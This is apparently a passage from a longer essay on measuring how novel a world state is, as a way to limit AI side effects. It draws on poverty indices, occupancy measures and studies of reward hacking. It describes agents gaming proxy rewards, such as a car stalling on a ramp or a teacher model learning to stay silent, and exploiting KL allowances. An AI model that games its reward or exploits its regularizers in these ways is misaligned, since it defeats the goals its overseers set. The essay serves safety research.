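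None of these versions depends on who has which income. Suppose the ten people swap incomes in reverse order, so that the richest person gets 2 dollars and one of the poorest gets 90. Incomes change by an average of 36.60 dollars, but the Wasserstein distance is zero because the list of incomes is the same. This would be a serious defect in a measure of how much an AI disrupts people's lives. It matters less in a measure of familiarity, because a society with the same range of lives is just as familiar when different people are living them.

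### The Foster–Greer–Thorbecke formula

The poverty rate has defects of its own, and economists have been trying to repair them since the 1970s. The most widely used repair is the formula that Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, introduced. It grew out of work on food poverty in Kenya, where the data showed how far each household fell short of an adequate diet. For a poverty line z and a population of N people,

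P_α = (1/N) Σ ((z − yⱼ)/z)^α,

where the sum runs over the poor and yⱼ is the income of poor person j. The fraction in the brackets is that person's shortfall as a share of the poverty line. The exponent α sets how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one:

- with α = 0, every poor person counts as 1, and P₀ is the poverty rate;
- with α = 1, each poor person counts in proportion to the shortfall, and P₁ is the poverty gap;
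- with α = 2, someone with twice the shortfall counts four times as much, and P₂ is the squared gap.

In the example, each of the three poor people falls short by one third of the line. The rate is 3/10, the gap is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/10 = 0.1, and the squared gap is (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/10, or about 0.033.

| Change | Mean | Wasserstein distance | Poverty rate | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
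| None | 22.1 | 0 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Three poorest get 3 dollars each | 22.4 | 0.3 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone gets 22.10 dollars | 22.1 | 20.7 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Richest person's income doubles | 31.1 | 9 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| One poor person gives 1 dollar to another | 22.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Everyone trades places in reverse order | 22.1 | 0 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.033 |

The exponent determines how each measure responds to the gift from one poor person to another, which leaves the giver with 1 dollar and brings the recipient up to the poverty line. The poverty rate falls, the gap stays the same and the squared gap rises. An AI that had to lower the poverty rate at the lowest cost would therefore have a reason to arrange such transfers, but not if it had to lower the squared gap instead.

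The rate also depends on whether a person exactly at the line counts as poor. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke counted such a person as poor in their original paper, but now count only people below the line (*The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, 2010). Under the older definition, the first plan leaves the poverty rate at 30 percent. The gap falls to zero under both definitions, because a person at the line has no shortfall. If a plan's measured distance depends on whether somebody has 3.00 or 3.01 dollars, people should record the gap alongside the rate.

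These formulas measure poverty, but Foster and colleagues report that other researchers have adapted them to obesity, corruption and the "graying" of populations. To measure novelty, one could replace the poverty line with the edge of the familiar range and the shortfall with the distance beyond that edge. With α = 0, the result would be the share of people living outside familiar conditions, and with α = 1 it would also reflect how far outside they were. If familiar incomes run from 2 to 90 dollars, doubling the richest income puts one person in ten outside the range, while giving everyone 22.10 dollars puts nobody outside it.

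The formula averages contributions that each depend only on one person's own condition. A country's score is therefore the average of its regions' scores, weighted by population, which lets a reviewer find out where a problem lies. But no formula of this kind can register a new pattern across people when each person's condition is familiar on its own.

### Deprivations that fall on the same person

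Poverty involves more than income, and separate rates for each problem don't show whether the same people have several problems at once. Suppose that in each of two towns of ten people, three have too little income, three have no clean water and three left school very early. In the first town, the same three people have all three problems and are in a desperate condition, while the other seven have none. In the second, nine people have one problem each. All three rates are 30 percent in both towns, so any measure that uses only these rates, including Mahalanobis distance, puts the distance between the towns at zero.

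Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed to count the deprivations of each person before adding up the population. Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, set out the steps:

1. Choose the conditions to check and the minimum for each, below which a person is deprived.
2. Give each condition a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. A person's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the conditions in which that person is deprived.
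3. Choose a second cut-off, k. A person is poor if the score is at least k, and the scores of everyone else become zero.
4. Compute H, the share of people who are poor, and A, the average score of the poor. The final measure is M₀ = H × A.

In their example, four people have scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.25, and k is 0.5. Two people are poor, so H is 0.5. Those two people have an average score of 0.75, so M₀ is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

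For the ten people, let each of the three conditions have a weight of one third. The result then depends on the second cut-off.

| | Three people have all three problems | Nine people have one problem each |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for each problem | 30% | 30% |
| M₀ when two problems make a person poor | 0.3 | 0 |
| M₀ when one problem makes a person poor | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| H when one problem makes a person poor | 30% | 90% |
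| A when one problem makes a person poor | 1 | 0.33 |

When a single problem is enough to make someone poor, M₀ is the weighted average of the separate rates, so it misses the difference too. The method detects it only if k is higher, or if people look at H and A separately. Alkire and colleagues recommend showing both H and A in every table, and give an example in which two societies have an M₀ of 0.375, but half the people are poor in one and three quarters in the other. According to MPPN, a network for officials who work on multidimensional poverty, Liberia and Senegal had nearly equal scores on a global index of this type in 2019. But 39.0 percent of poor people in Liberia lacked both sanitation and drinking water, compared with 21.9 percent in Senegal.

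The Wasserstein distance can also detect the change, without a second cut-off, if it is applied to all three conditions together. Each person is then a point with three coordinates, and each problem a person gains or loses counts as one change. Turning the first town into the second takes at least 12 changes, because three people lose two problems each and six others gain one each. The distance is therefore 1.2 changes per person, even though the distance for each problem on its own is zero.

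All of these calculations need data on several conditions of the same person, which are often missing. Decerf, Ferrando and Menyhert (2026), in *Multidimensional Poverty*, note that surveys of income or health usually don't cover both. They propose assuming a fixed amount of overlap between the two kinds of poverty. They tested this in six countries where the true overlap is known, counting people as poor if they were poor in either respect. Comparisons between societies were more accurate than those that used only one survey, whatever overlap they assumed. Assuming that the two kinds of poverty were independent worked almost as well as any other assumption.

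This is encouraging for comparisons of poverty, but measuring novelty requires more caution. If 30 percent of people are poor in money and 30 percent are poor in health, between 30 and 60 percent are poor in at least one respect, depending on the overlap. Someone who assumes independence will always report 51 percent. In their simulations, Decerf and colleagues found the largest benefit where poverty rates varied widely but the overlap was fairly stable. An AI that reorganizes a society may well change the overlap, and a measure that assumes a fixed overlap cannot detect that change.

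### The unit of precedent

To judge whether a condition has occurred before, we have to choose a unit of precedent, meaning what the condition must have happened to, such as a person, a country or the whole world. The larger the unit, the fewer past cases there are to compare with.

A world in which nobody lives below a very low poverty line would be unprecedented as a whole, but familiar if the unit is the person, because everyone in it would have an income that many people have had before. It would also be familiar for some countries, because a few rich ones have had almost nobody below such a line for decades.

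*One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (Muandet and Schölkopf, 2014) distinguishes groups whose members are abnormal from groups that are abnormal even though their members are normal. The second kind is harder to find. For example, a particle physicist looking for the Higgs boson may find nothing odd about any single collision, but a slight excess of one type of collision reveals the new particle. *A Survey on Social Media Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes the same difficulty with groups of users who act together, since each member usually looks normal.

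Muandet and Schölkopf treat each group as a single point that represents the whole distribution of its members. The similarity of two groups is the average similarity of all pairs made up of one member from each. If the similarity of two members is the product of their incomes, the average depends only on the two groups' mean incomes, so the ten people look the same before and after equalization. A bell-shaped formula, which gives high values to members with close incomes and low values to others, preserves everything about the distributions. The program then learns a boundary around most of the groups it has been given and flags those that fall outside.

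This works for galaxies and collisions because there are very many of them. *Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2020), which proposes another method, defines a group as anomalous only relative to a data set in which normal groups greatly outnumber anomalous ones. One can at least attempt such a comparison with the roughly two hundred countries. But there is only one world, and treating each year as a separate world helps little because each year is so similar to the one before.

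The fact that one country has lived through a condition is only partial evidence that the whole world could, because a country can rely on other countries whose conditions differ from its own. A country with few young people can bring in nurses and builders from abroad, and a country without poverty can buy cheap clothes that poor people sewed elsewhere. Neither arrangement would be possible if every country were in the same condition.

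The whole world is not always the most cautious unit to measure, though. Suppose an AI puts 8,000 people, one in a million of a world population of 8 billion, on an island in conditions that nobody has ever known. If their daily incomes rise by 1,000 dollars each, the worldwide distribution moves by a tenth of a cent on average. This change almost disappears in world figures but is obvious when each person is checked individually. A careful measure would therefore record distances for persons, countries and the world separately, without averaging them.

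### Is it enough that every person's life is familiar?

One could argue that only individual lives matter when judging how familiar a world is. People learn to judge good and bad by living their own lives and watching those around them. If every life in a future world resembles lives that people have already known, they can judge each one reliably, and there seems to be nothing left to judge. Nobody directly experiences a population statistic such as mean income or a Wasserstein distance. On this view, a world without poverty is clearly familiar, since people have known comfortable lives before.

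The argument is a strong objection to measures that treat any unusual total as alarming. But it depends on the assumption that a life can stay the same while the lives around it change, and at least three kinds of effect make this doubtful.

A society's age structure can be unfamiliar even when every person's age is familiar. Suppose that equal numbers of people are born every year, everyone works from 20 to 65, and everyone dies at the same age. If that age is 80, people work for 45 years and are retired for 15, so there are three workers per retired person. If it is 100, they are retired for 35 years, and there are about 1.3 workers per retired person. People have lived to 100 before, but in societies with far more younger people per old person to pay for pensions and provide care.

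The poverty formula, which Foster and colleagues mention can be adapted to age, shows the difference when applied to the whole population. The share of people above a line of 65 years rises from 19 to 35 percent, and the gap version, which also counts how far above the line they are, more than quadruples.

The second effect is on bargaining power. Some workers have always had enough savings to refuse a bad job. Suppose a town has 100 workers and 90 unpleasant jobs. If five workers can afford to refuse, employers still have 95 people for 90 jobs and can keep wages low. If 20 can afford to refuse, only 80 people are left for those jobs, and employers must raise wages, improve the work or leave some of it undone. Each worker who refuses is in a familiar position, but once more than ten can refuse, the labor market works differently for everyone, including people whose own savings haven't changed.

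The third is relative status, which can change even if a person's own circumstances don't. If the other nine people in the example all rise to 90 dollars, the tenth has the same income but is no longer the richest person in town. Things the tenth person could buy because others had less, such as the house with the best view or a servant's labor, now cost more or aren't available.

Economists have disagreed about how to account for a person's position among others. Amartya Sen, whose work on poverty prompted the 1984 formula, weighted each poor person's shortfall by rank, so that among five poor people the poorest person's shortfall counts five times and the least poor person's counts once. Foster and colleagues reply that such weights may depend too little on a person's own condition and too much on the exact conditions of other poor people. They prefer to weight each shortfall by its own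 size, so that the weight doesn't depend on other people.

Someone who wants to keep the person as the unit can handle all three examples by adding variables to the description of each life. The description of a hundred-year-old could include the number of younger people nearby, a worker's could include how easily others can refuse the same job, and everyone's could include a rank. This catches most of the problem, but the added variables describe other people too, and with enough of these variables the person-by-person check becomes a check of the population. It also requires people to think of the right variables in advance. In the town where everyone gets 22.10 dollars, each person's income equals the average, which is familiar. The description shows what is new only if it includes how many of a person's neighbors have exactly the same income.

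A world state can be unfamiliar even when every life in it is familiar, at least if each life is described by its own income, age and health. But people still have far more to base their judgments on when they recognize every life than when they recognize none.

### Records that nobody notices

An unprecedented total does not necessarily make conditions unfamiliar. World population has set a new record every year for generations, and total output, the number of people who can read and the number of people over eighty have set records in most years. People did not become less sure that cruelty is wrong, or that friends should keep their promises, when the population passed eight billion.

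Some records would occur even without any underlying change, because in a long list of variables a few are usually out of range by chance. Requiring an AI to avoid every world-level record would therefore rule out ordinary life.

This reply defeats any measure based only on whether an aggregate is outside its past range, but it is weaker against one that also accounts for how far outside it is. World population passed its records by about 1 or 2 percent a year, which gave schools, farms and governments time to adjust. A powerful AI might not allow that time. It is also hard to know how much past records unsettled people's values, because those who now find the results normal grew up with them.

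The kind of aggregate matters as well as the margin. A population of 8.3 billion instead of 8.2 billion leaves nearly every family, workplace and street as it would have been. A fall from three workers per retired person to 1.3 affects how much the young must pay, how long people work and who looks after the frail, and people already disagree about what the generations owe each other. Designers who include an aggregate should therefore be able to say how it affects people's lives. The ratio of workers to retired people would meet that standard, but total population seldom would.

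## The end state and the technology that produces it

In a thought experiment from the Alignment Forum, an AI has learned surgery from the records of human surgeons. Each record shows a surgeon cutting out a tumor with a scalpel, along with a score that roughly reflects how many cancer cells remained. The AI now has its own patient and can cut out the tumor with a scalpel, cut it out more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

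An AI that only imitates will use the scalpel. It can copy the best surgeons in the records, but it can't do much better than them. An AI that only maximizes the score may well use the acid, since a dissolved patient has no cancer cells left. Most people would prefer the laser, but a test of whether the method is familiar can't distinguish it from the acid, because no surgeon in the records used either.

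Comparing the results does separate the laser from the acid. In the records, patients with high scores tended to survive the operation, live for some years afterwards, pay more tax (because they lived longer) and thank the surgeon. If the AI's results must share these features, the laser passes and the acid fails. But people who live longer are also more prone to dementia, so an AI that preserved every feature would have a reason to keep that risk high. It would also have a reason to prod its patients into thanking it. People would have to tell the AI which features it may change.

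Comparing results works much less well in an example from Arbital, where someone asks a powerful AI to paint all cars pink. The AI could use ordinary paint or coat the cars with tiny pink machines that copy themselves. On the day the job is finished, the streets look the same either way, and the only visible novelty is the color of the cars. But the machines may keep copying themselves and consume some bystanders.

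Arbital raises the possibility of separating these cases by asking which consequences are typical of the task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice, while very few lead to a spreading swarm, so only the swarm would count as a side effect. One difficulty it raises is that people who ask an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant want as little radioactivity released as possible, not the amount that a typical shutdown would release. A cancer cure presents a further problem because nobody knows what the typical ways of achieving one are.

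### Action distributions and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from numerical rewards, has a formal version of this distinction. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, written π(a | s). These probabilities form the policy's action distribution. Its occupancy measure records how much of its time the agent spends in each state and what it does there:

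μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The term 1{…} is 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. E_π is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a value between those limits gives later steps less weight. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. Adding the entries for all the actions in a state gives the state-only occupancy measure, μ_π(s).

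Two policies can have similar action distributions and very different occupancy measures. Suppose a robot shepherd closes a gate every evening. Its old policy leaves the gate open one evening in a thousand, and its new policy one evening in fifty. Once the gate has been open for a night, the sheep are gone for good. The probability of leaving the gate open has risen by less than two percentage points, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the state "sheep gone" makes up 9 percent of the old policy's occupancy measure and 66 percent of the new one's.

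The formal distinction does not exactly match the one between route and end state. A state-only occupancy measure includes the conditions an agent passes through as well as those it ends in. It also includes a new technology if the state description does. If the description includes the color of a car but not the composition of its paint, the measure leaves out the pink machines.

### Correlated proxies

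Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to study reward hacking, in which software earns a high proxy reward by doing badly at the real task. They start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. Write R for the true reward and R̃ for the proxy. The proxy is correlated with correlation r if r is above zero and

r = E[ (R̃ − J̃)/σ̃ · (R − J)/σ ],

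where E averages over the base policy's occupancy measure. J and J̃ are the average true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are their standard deviations. The definition puts no limit on how far the two rewards differ in states the base policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

This is a precise version of extremal Goodhart, with the base policy's occupancy measure in the role of the reference set. It leads to a guarantee. Let G be a new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, in units of σ, and let G̃ be its gain in proxy reward, in units of σ̃. Then

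G ≥ (1/r) · [ G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the sum of μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) over all states and actions, minus 1. It is zero when the two policies have the same occupancy measure. For a given proxy gain, the lower bound on the true gain falls as χ² grows. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

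The theorem applies only if every state the new policy enters, and every action it takes there, has nonzero probability under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if every improvement requires something the base policy never does, the guarantee cannot show any gain. The surgeon's laser is such a case. But they also prove a state-only version for tasks whose rewards depend only on the state, which allows new actions as long as they lead to states the base policy already reaches. If the state description covers only the patient, and some scalpel patients also ended up alive and free of cancer, this version can allow the laser.

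Penalizing changes in the action distribution provides no such guarantee. For nearly any such penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the base policy. The case resembles the shepherd's gate. The new policy doubles a small chance of entering a bad state that it cannot leave, and that state has a high proxy reward.

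### Four simulations and a tomato garden

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in four fairly realistic settings.

| Setting | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, with some self-driving cars among human drivers | short commutes | high average speed | imitation of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic, with a choice of lockdown levels | includes the political cost of decisions | leaves out that cost | imitation of hand-written strategies and real governments' strategies |
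| Glucose, with insulin doses for simulated diabetic patients | the patient's health | gives priority to saving money on insulin | imitation of an existing insulin controller |
| Chatbot | score from a model with 8 billion parameters | score from a model with 70 million | a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on example answers |

They also used a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy reward is high when it stands in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appear watered from there. The base policy was a good one that took a random action 10 percent of the time.

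In every setting, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty led to reward hacking. In the traffic simulation, a self-driving car stopped on the highway ramp and stayed there. This raised the average speed because cars already on the highway did not have to let anyone merge, but the people stuck on the ramp never got to work.

Each penalty compared a policy with the base policy by its action distribution, the states it visited, or its states and actions together. The formula was either the chi-squared divergence or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the usual choice for chatbots. Suppose a policy spends 1 percent of its time in a state where the base policy spends 0.001 percent, a ratio of 1,000. KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, so the state adds 0.01 × 6.9, or about 0.07, whereas chi-squared uses the ratio itself,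 so the state adds about 10.

Nobody can compute the occupancy measures directly in settings like these, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and used its output to estimate the ratio. They trained each version five times, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the median true reward at the penalty strength that worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

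| Penalty on | Formula | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Actions | KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| States | χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States | KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States and actions | χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| States and actions | KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
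| No penalty | – | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | – | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on true reward | – | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty did far better than no penalty. But in the pandemic and glucose settings, the action-based penalties gave no real gain over the base policy. The KL version led by 0.06 in the pandemic setting, which is no larger than the spread between its seeds. The glucose setting shows why action-based penalties can fail, since a policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at each step. This barely changes its action distribution, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalties on states and actions together beat action-based penalties in all four settings where both were tried.

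State-only penalties had a more mixed record, which matters to anyone who wants to judge only conditions. They did best in the pandemic setting but clearly worse than the combined penalties in the glucose setting. In traffic, the chi-squared version barely improved on the base policy. The KL version had a good median there, but its results varied so much across seeds that at least one run must have failed badly.

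The chatbot column has no separate figures for states because both approaches give the same result there. Chatbot training usually treats a whole answer as one action, with nothing after it. Even if each word counts as a separate action, the KL penalties are equal, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of words leads to any given text. Unlike this text, most states of the world, such as a car being pink, don't show how they came about.

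Simulations like these can show how a particular failure arises, and the glucose result is good evidence that small changes in behavior can add up to a large change in conditions. They are much weaker evidence about powerful AI. The pandemic policy was a network with two layers of 128 units, and the language model was small even for 2024. More importantly, no policy could invent anything, because the simulators' programmers fixed the possible actions in advance. Someone measuring the real world also has no large sample of future states to give a second network, and would have to rely on predictions.

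The penalty strengths were chosen by comparing true rewards, as Krakovna and colleagues' were, and some results depended heavily on the strength. At a quarter of the best strength, the combined chi-squared penalty in the traffic setting gave a true reward of −54.35, nearly as bad as using no penalty.

Caution also limited improvement more in some settings than in others. In traffic and glucose, the best penalized policies achieved about 84 and 86 percent of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic setting the best one achieved only about 21 percent. Some of that gap may come from the pandemic proxy, which left out political cost.

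### When the base policy is an imitator

Most of these base policies imitated some other behavior. The base models behind chatbots are also imitators, since they learn to predict text that people wrote. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI can stay close to an imitator while behaving in ways the imitated people never would.

For example, surgeons never dissolve a patient in acid, but suppose an imitator trained on limited data gives acid a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the data can't rule it out. An AI that, like the imitator, uses acid in 1 operation out of 1,000 has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the surgeons. Training makes the imitator assign high probability to what surgeons do, but it doesn't ensure that the imitator assigns zero probability to what they would never do.

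An AI with a KL allowance can go further. If the imitator gives a behavior probability q, the AI uses ln(1/q) nats of its allowance to follow that behavior with certainty (nats are like bits, but use the natural logarithm). With an allowance of 10 nats, it can adopt any behavior to which the imitator gives a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. If the imitator then predicts that the behavior will continue, continuing it uses almost no more of the allowance.

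Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. In one such hypothesis, surgeons operate normally until some unprecedented event E, and from then on do whatever earns the AI nearly the highest possible reward. This hypothesis fits every record so far, just as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far. If describing the switch adds Δ bits to a program, the hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the one in which surgeons always operate normally. With Δ = 20, that is about one millionth. Once E occurs, the AI can therefore pursue its reward for as long as it runs with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, however safely the surgeons behaved.

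More data does not fix this, because nothing that happens before E can count against the hypothesis. It only increases the number of bits needed to describe a new event, because the simple ones have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous data sets.

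The experiment used Mixtral, a language model then close to the best available. The AI being trained played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive a third model rated each student reply. Over the whole conversation, the teacher's KL divergence from Mixtral had to stay within a fixed limit.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing too, and its empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used almost the whole allowance to make silence more likely but could not guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues think it very unlikely that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations looked like this. When another language model compared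 pairs of transcripts, it preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

Longer conversations with the same total allowance didn't make the teacher behave more normally. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with an allowance of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the teacher used fewer nats per word on average. A measure of novelty that averages over time could miss this change, because the AI departs from familiar behavior once and then keeps the new habit.

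The theory and the experiment only partly support each other. No real computer can run the theory's idealized imitator. In the theorem, the dangerous behavior is simple because a short program can describe how to maximize reward, whereas the teacher's silence in the experiment is simple for unrelated reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. That silence is also not a catastrophe. But the experiment does show an AI turning a behavior that is unlikely under its imitator into a fixed habit, and the rest of the argument depends on this step.

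A chi-squared penalty for that step would be far larger. If the imitator assigns a behavior 1 chance in 22,000, always choosing that behavior incurs a penalty of about 10 under KL but up to about 22,000 under chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot results are consistent with this. In comparisons with the base policy's answers, the five runs with a KL penalty won between 12 and 54 percent of the time, while those with a chi-squared penalty all won between 52 and 54 percent. However, the penalty depends only on the probability. An imitator of surgeons might also give a laser 1 chance in 22,000, and the penalty for using the laser would then be the same as for the acid.

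Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their imitator considers every hypothesis about the surgeons that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. Suppose three hypotheses put the chance of a scalpel at 90, 95 and 100 percent, and the chance of a laser at 10, 5 and 0 percent. The imitator assigns 90 percent to the scalpel and 0 to the laser. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, it asks a human for help. If the true account of the surgeons is among the hypotheses it considers, then an AI close to this imitator is at least as close to the surgeons, and never does anything the surgeons would never do. Requests for help become rare over time.

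Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a group of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible. They also concede that any method of this kind may limit what a superhuman AI can achieve, as in the surgical example, where the zero that rules out acid also rules out the laser.

### Should an unfamiliar route count?

The argument for judging how a state is produced is that people learn about side effects from experience with particular methods. Refrigerators that used chlorofluorocarbons kept food cold, as ice had, so the result in the kitchen was familiar. But chemists took more than forty years to work out that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A rule that treated the new refrigerant as a departure from familiar conditions would at least have given people a reason to ask where it went after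 it leaked.

But penalizing novelty also blocks invention. If people already knew how to cure every cancer, they would not need an AI to find the steps, so any cure it finds must be new in some respect. When surgeons began to operate under ether in the 1840s, putting a patient to sleep for an operation was strange, but patients came through with much less pain. A strict test of methods would have rejected ether and nearly every later advance in surgery.

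How new a method seems also depends on how people describe it. A laser and a scalpel are alike in a coarse description, because both cut out the growth and leave the rest of the patient in place, while acid does not. Under that description, even a test that compares methods accepts the laser and rejects the acid. But someone has to decide that cutting is the important feature, and a future cure may not resemble anything surgeons do now.

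Another answer is to let the penalty shrink as the AI learns. One rule of thumb proposed for this problem subtracts five standard deviations of uncertainty from an option's estimated value. Suppose the scalpel has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the laser 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The scalpel scores 4 and the laser −2, so the AI uses the scalpel. If careful tests on tissue then cut the laser's standard deviation to 0.4, its score rises to 6 and the AI uses the laser instead. The rule therefore gives the AI a reason to experiment cautiously before it operates, much as medical researchers do.

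This is a good answer for lasers, because researchers can try one on a small scale and stop. It is less convincing for a machine that copies itself, since a failed test may be impossible to contain. Experiments also can't settle every kind of uncertainty. They can show whether a treatment lengthens life, but if Steiner is right, they can't show which of several reasonable models of a person's values is true.

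The opposite position is that only conditions should count, because people live with the conditions rather than the methods that produced them. A patient whose cancer is gone can live an ordinary life whether a scalpel or a laser removed it. Comparing conditions also reveals the slow drift in the glucose simulation, which comparing actions missed.

A measure based on living conditions can rate a world as familiar even when it contains something able to transform it. For example, an AI might build ten thousand automated laboratories to cure a disease, cure it, and leave the laboratories running under its own control. Incomes, life expectancy and family life may all be within their familiar ranges when the last patient is cured, but the AI can now design and release any organism it chooses, which no one could do before the project began.

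Occupancy measures don't solve this problem automatically, even though they cover the future. With γ = 0.99, the value Laidlaw and colleagues used outside the chatbot setting, everything from step 500 onwards makes up only about 0.7 percent of the measure. If the laboratories do nothing noticeable before then and the description doesn't include them, the measure will hardly change.

### Counting what the route leaves behind

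A possible compromise is to judge the end state but include lasting capabilities in its description. The description might cover machines that can copy themselves, the number of groups able to make a new disease, and how much industry or computing power any one party controls. Each would have a familiar range, as income and life expectancy do. A new method would then count as a departure only to the extent that it left behind new capabilities.

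These variables have to describe what something can do, not just how much of it exists. Suppose the pink machines weigh one gram in total when the last car is finished, and their mass can double every day. That weight is negligible, but after thirty days of doubling they would weigh about 1,070 metric tons. The variable should therefore be something like the amount they could produce within a month.

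The list would also help with a problem that Arbital describes for measures of an AI's own impact. If an AI builds a second AI to take over the task when the first one stops, each can reason that the work would have gone ahead without it, and count its own impact as almost nothing. If the description of the end state includes the number of such systems, that number will be one higher than before, whichever of them did the work.

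The table shows how three tests would treat several plans, assuming a strict route test and the list of capabilities above.

| Plan | Familiar route? | Familiar end state, without capabilities? | Familiar end state, with capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tumor by laser | no | yes | yes |
| Dissolve the patient in acid | no | no | no |
| Use ordinary pink paint | yes | yes | yes |
| Use pink machines that could copy themselves again | no | yes | no |
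| Use pink machines that all fall apart afterwards | no | yes | yes |
| Cool food with chlorofluorocarbons in 1930 | no | yes | yes |

The compromise does well on the first four plans, but the refrigerant passes because the list omits long-lived gases, which hardly anyone in 1930 would have thought to add. Including lasting substances would fix this case, but there will always be some residue that nobody thought of. So the best remaining reason to give an unfamiliar route some weight is as a signal to look harder for what it leaves behind, even when every listed variable is normal.

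When the machines fall apart, the knowledge of how to build them remains. If knowledge counts as a capability, a cure for cancer may fail the test as well, since anyone who learns to control cell growth has probably learned something about using cells to do harm. If it doesn't count, the test leaves out a result that may outlast all the machinery. One could count only what someone could do within, say, a year, using the remaining knowledge and equipment. Instructions that require a factory nobody has built would then count for less than a working machine, but the one-year limit would be another cut-off that people have to justify.

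Some routes to an end state leave no lasting trace in it. An AI might test drugs on people without their consent and then restore them to perfect health, and the end state would be the same as if it had asked. People already have firm views about consent, so they hardly need a measure of novelty to object to this. A separate rule against such methods would be simpler than making the distance measure detect them.

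The description can catch these cases without recording a state's whole history if it includes only the differences that affect what can happen next. A patient recovering from a laser operation has much the same future as one recovering from a scalpel operation, while a street of self-copying pink cars has a very different future from a street of painted ones. If the description recorded everything about how a state came about, judging the state would amount to judging the route, as it does with a chatbot's text, and the laser would fail again.

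## Weighting differences by what people value

All the measures so far start from differences between descriptions of the world, and someone then decides how much each difference counts. Alex Turner thinks this is the wrong place to start when judging how much a change matters. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, from the series *Reframing Impact* (2019), he argues that a change matters to people through its effect on what they can still achieve.

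If someone jumbled stars that nobody can ever reach, an enormous amount of matter would move and nobody would be worse off. Losing keys or failing an exam involves hardly any matter, but it can ruin someone's week or career. Turner also asks the reader to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first without knowing what anything is made of and then with ordinary knowledge, and predicts that it would feel equally important both times. He uses "attainable utility" to mean how well someone could do from now on, judged by her own goals.

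One commenter illustrates the idea with a pile of money. It makes little difference to the owner whether the pile is fifty steps in front of her or fifty steps behind, because she can easily walk to it. Moving the pile from the moon to Alpha Centauri adds more than four light years to the distance but makes no difference to her, because she can't reach it in either place.

Another commenter thought distance between world states would work well enough if the AI used its own description of the world. The commenter argued that any useful AI ignores the air molecules it displaces, and that an AI that might need to harm people to reach its goals must already treat people as important. But such an AI would describe people in ways that suit its goals. It might record where they are standing and whether they can reach the off-switch, but not whether they are lonely.

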